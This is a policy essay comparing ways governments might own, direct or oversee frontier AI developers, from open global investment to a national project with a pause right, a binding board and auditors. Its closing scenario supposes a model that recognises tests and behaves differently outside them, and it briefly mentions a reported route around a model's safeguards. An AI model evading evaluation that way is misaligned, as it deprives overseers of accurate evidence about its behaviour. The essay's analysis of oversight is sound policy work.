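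Investors would need some reason to believe the promise not to nationalize. Bostrom's suggestions include building data centres that run only while enough participating governments keep sending a digitally signed message. Any two-thirds of those governments might then be able to shut them down. This would protect foreign investors, but Congress would be unlikely to accept it because it would also let other countries shut down American AI.

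Bostrom considers open investment fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini index of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. An American project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. The difference is small, and a person who can't afford shares has no direct stake under open investment either. Investors would at least learn more than they do from a private company, because listed companies must disclose their finances and main risks. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November moved the industry a little closer to this model.

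### Control without ownership

A government can also direct a company without owning any of it. In soft nationalization, officials gradually combine separate powers, such as vetting staff, restricting customers, allocating chips and classifying research, until the company needs their agreement for most important decisions. Shareholders still own the company and keep the profits.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the United States is already on this path. It predicts that officials will first demand information, then require permission for some training runs and releases, and later bring companies into classified work and direct some of their computing power. A full takeover would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred. China has less reason to seize its AI companies because it can already steer them through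 registration rules, procurement and access to computing, and a takeover might drive away their best researchers.

Officials may have a good reason for each step, but nobody has to justify the steps taken together. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud division alerted the government to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before officials restricted the model in June. It was unclear afterwards whether the developer, the cloud provider or one of several agencies had the authority to decide on a release. Outsiders can't hold anyone to account for a decision if they don't know who made it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and here it involves government agencies as well as companies.

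### Public shares in AI companies

A public stake gives the state some of the profit and sometimes a vote. Trump said on 5 June 2026 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that Altman had already pitched the idea to officials. At the time there was no legal mechanism for it, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. By July OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, explains that Altman's idea was for every leading AI company to do the same.

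The best-known precedent, the U.S. government's stake in Intel, gave the government very little control. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company under other programmes. It took no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Taxpayers gain if the shares rise, but officials can't use the stake to question a decision. Two months earlier, the government had taken a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel. The share carries no claim on profits but lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A golden share that covered the release and internal use of dangerous models would do more for AI safety than a claim on 10% of a developer's profits.

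Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make the largest AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. It would apply to companies with yearly revenue of at least $200 million and give the government equal representation on their boards, with power to block harmful decisions (杨, *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金*). An independent commission would run the fund, which might be worth $7 trillion and pay each American about $1,000 in the first year (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*).

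These payments would give voters a reason to want AI companies to grow quickly. If OpenAI is worth $850 billion and a safety order cuts its value by 10%, a government with a 5% stake loses about $4 billion, and one with a 50% stake loses more than $42 billion. A larger stake therefore gives officials more power to stop a dangerous release but also a stronger financial reason to allow it. Sanders's commission would face this conflict because it would both manage the fund and block harmful decisions. Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the two jobs to separate bodies, as it eventually did with the Atomic Energy Commission.

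David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objected that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government. Lichtenberg raises the more immediate problem that some of these companies lose a great deal of money. OpenAI's own documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, so a government that paid cash for new shares might be bailing the company out.

### Comsat and Intelsat

Congress has put government-appointed directors on the board of a private technology company before. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 set up Comsat to build a commercial satellite network. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half of its shares and the public bought the other half. Each group elected six directors, and the president appointed three more with the Senate's consent.

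The other 12 directors could outvote the three presidential directors, and the act gave those three no special powers. Outside bodies did more to make Comsat answerable. The Federal Communications Commission regulated its rates and made sure suppliers could compete for its contracts. NASA launched its satellites and advised on the technology, and Comsat had to tell the State Department about its negotiations abroad. It also reported to Congress every year, and the attorney general could sue it for departing from the purposes of the act. The company still had a conflict of interest, because AT&T, its largest shareholder, also owned undersea cables that competed with satellites.

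Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat, an international consortium that began in 1964 and owned the satellites jointly. Members put in capital, paid to use the system and earned a return on their investment. Comsat managed the network and started with 61% of the votes, enough to block any decision. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members, so Comsat couldn't make them alone.

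The other members accepted this only as an interim arrangement. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, every country had one vote in an assembly, while a board of governors made most business decisions. Governors' votes depended on how much their members had invested, but none could cast more than 40% of the total. A major decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of how much their members had invested. Because of the second option, the United States could no longer block a decision that nearly everyone else wanted.

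Intelsat shows that a leading country can give up some control once a project works. But that took nine years, and the members were sharing telephone circuits, which posed no catastrophic risk. Intelsat also didn't stop the Soviet Union and its allies from setting up a rival, Intersputnik.

### An allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, also proposes that several countries pay for one project. The United States, its allies and private companies would start with a pilot of the shared training cluster. If it worked, they would build larger clusters and might eventually buy all of the most advanced chips. Private developers could then join the project or work on smaller models. Participating countries would get access to the models, and companies could profit from them.

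The American government would make the final decisions. Allies and companies would expect to hear about plans and give their views, but probably wouldn't have a vote. Their main power would be to leave. That threat would matter because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and other allies have researchers or cheap electricity. It would be most effective before the allies had paid for the cluster and delivered the chips, because the project could keep using both after they left. Allies could strengthen their position by asking for an expiry date, like the one in Intelsat's first agreement, so that the United States would have to renegotiate when the agreement ended.

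Belfield ranks an allied project, a national project and private companies on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. The national project comes first only for security, and private companies only for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and several depend on allies having real influence. If Washington consulted allies only as a formality, the project would be much closer to a national one.

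### The national laboratories

A national project wouldn't have to be staffed by civil servants. The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, decides the main programmes and pays the costs. The contractor, which can be a university, company or nonprofit, employs the staff and manages the daily work for a fee. Part of that fee usually depends on a yearly government assessment.

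This gives the government an unusually direct way to punish failure. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store in New Mexico, closing the store for almost three years. The department cut the fee of the company running Los Alamos by about 90% for that year and later gave the contract to another group, but the laboratory kept its equipment and most of its staff. A government that tried to replace the managers of a private AI company would find it much harder to keep the work going.

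Laboratories also answer to people outside the department. Inspectors general and Congress's auditors can examine them, and the department must give access to the outside safety board for nuclear weapons sites and respond to its recommendations. Each year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories must also give their own assessments of the country's nuclear weapons, after teams of experts have challenged their conclusions. Cabinet secretaries can add comments, but the president must send the assessments to Congress unchanged, including any warnings.

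Having more than one weapons laboratory also helps accountability, because scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore have the clearances and expertise to review each other's designs. A single AI project that hired most of the country's experts would lose this check unless it kept two teams with separate managers.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One important difference is that the government built the first nuclear laboratories itself, whereas private companies already own most of what an AI project would need.

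### A single national project

The government could buy the frontier AI companies, but Anthropic alone was worth $1.3 trillion in November. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for taking them without compensation. But the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. A cheaper route would be to control the supply of advanced chips so that only the national project could train the largest models. The government could perhaps do this under the Defense Production Act, though it is uncertain whether the act allows it.

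Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but asks how to make one safer. The main safeguards would be:

- **A right to pause.** Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the order and would have no contact with the model, so that it couldn't talk them out of it. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.
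- **A board with binding authority.** Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts. A supermajority would have to approve each major step, including internal use of a new model, after reading a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe.
- **A way to dissent.** A panel from outside an employee's chain of command would have to resolve the employee's objection. Someone else could present the case to keep the employee anonymous.
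- **Separate auditors.** A special inspector general could check whether the project followed its rules, while another team estimated the risk without having to manage it.

The president could also order a halt, but the board would have the final say on whether training resumed after a safety pause. This imbalance is sensible because a mistaken halt would delay the project, whereas continuing by mistake could be catastrophic. The proposal does less to address misuse by the project's own leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse sets aside concentration of power as a separate subject, and would keep the board out of decisions about how to use AI against other countries.

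The table compares the models, from the least public control to the most.

| | Who decides | Who profits | Who can stop the work | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Company managers | Shareholders worldwide, and governments through taxes | The company or the host government | Regulators, and shareholders in part |
| Soft nationalization | Company managers, with growing official direction | Shareholders | The company, or officials with a suitable power | Officials |
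| Minority stake, as in Intel | The company's board | Shareholders, including the state | The company; the stake adds no power to stop it | The same people as before |
| Half stake, as in Sanders's bill | A board on which the government has equal representation | Shareholders and the public | The company or the government's representatives | The board and the public commission |
| Allied partnership | The US government, after consultation | Companies and participating countries | The US government; allies can leave | Participating governments and companies |
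| National project with safeguards | Project leaders, with the board's approval for major steps | The state, unless Congress decides otherwise | The board, the president and, briefly, the staff | The president, the board and internal auditors |

### What closer control gains and loses

Security is the clearest gain from a government project. Companies can't yet protect their models from the most capable states, and the government could impose much stricter rules. Belfield says these might include intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices, and expects them to slow research and put off recruits. Secrecy doesn't guarantee security either. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, was so secret that Harry Truman learned about it only after becoming president in April 1945, yet by then the physicist Klaus Fuchs was already passing its secrets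 to the Soviet Union. Governments can also help private companies with security, so this benefit alone doesn't justify a takeover.

A single project would also end the race between American developers. It could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without losing customers to a less careful rival. But it might make the race with China worse. Chinese leaders could reasonably see an American state project as a military threat and speed up their own. Bostrom expects including foreign shareholders to reduce this danger, and Belfield expects the same from including allied governments. Neither arrangement would reassure China much if the United States still controlled the most capable models.

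Supporters can also argue that responsibility would be clearer, since one director would answer for the project instead of five companies and several agencies. That helps only if someone outside the project can question the director. The Manhattan Project had a clear chain of command, but officials hid its funding from most of Congress and the cabinet. Belfield adds that secrecy contributed to Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that didn't exist. Officials with better evidence could not discuss it openly.

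The greatest danger is that a few people would control both the technology and the institutions meant to restrain it. A president who wants to misuse the police or the army normally needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some may refuse. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate much of the work of the police and the army, as well as intelligence analysis and propaganda. Private companies could misuse AGI too, but a government can investigate them and a rival can offer an alternative. If the developer, the tester and the main customer all reported to the president, no regulator would be independent of the project.

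Congress would therefore need to keep some expertise outside the project, for example by moving CAISI out of the executive branch's control or funding a second laboratory to test the project's models. It should also control the project's income, because a project that could sell AI services and keep the money might not need Congress to approve its budget.

### When leaders overrule the safety staff

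Suppose the leaders of a project want a new model to run most of their research because they believe a Chinese laboratory is close behind. The model has passed its formal tests, but the safety staff oppose the plan because they think the model recognises tests and behaves differently outside them. A rule that required approval only before public release would not apply, since the model would stay inside the project.

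Under open global investment, the staff could go to the company's board or to a regulator. The regulator could stop the plan if the law covered internal use. Shareholders might sell their shares or replace directors, but they would probably learn about the dispute too late. Staff could also resign and join a competitor, if there were one, but competition would also give the leaders a reason to hurry.

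Soft nationalization would give the company's staff more officials to approach, some of whom might already work in its offices. The result would depend on which official they reached, since a safety agency might try to delay the plan, while a defence agency that wanted the model might encourage it. If the company's leaders changed their minds, they could still refuse to go ahead, though the government might punish them for it.

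A stake like the one in Intel would change nothing. Sanders's public directors could block the plan if someone told them about it and they were willing to put safety ahead of the fund's value. The three presidential directors on a board like Comsat's could demand an explanation, but the other directors could outvote them. The attorney general could still ask a court to intervene, but probably only if the plan conflicted with the purposes Congress had written into law.

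In Belfield's partnership, allied governments would have their own experts to assess the warning. They could object privately and threaten to withhold money or chips from the next cluster. This might persuade the United States to wait, especially if several allies agreed, but it wouldn't legally prevent the country from using the current model that afternoon.

A national project without safeguards would leave its staff in much the same position as the Manhattan Project's scientists. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly announced surrender terms. They sent it through official channels, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

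Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards would give the staff a much better chance. The leaders would have to present a safety case, and the staff could give their evidence to the board. If approval needed four votes out of five, two doubtful members could stop the plan. The leaders might then argue that using the model was a strategic decision about China and so outside the board's authority. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that there is no clear line between technical safety and strategy. The president might also replace the doubtful members. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on which the proposed board is partly modelled.

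Congress could make this harder by passing a law that treats any internal use of a new model as a safety decision. It could also borrow the rule for the weapons laboratories and require that congressional leaders receive the board's refusal and the staff's objections, unchanged, before the project goes ahead. The president might still find a way to proceed, but some people outside the project would know about the warning in time to act on it.
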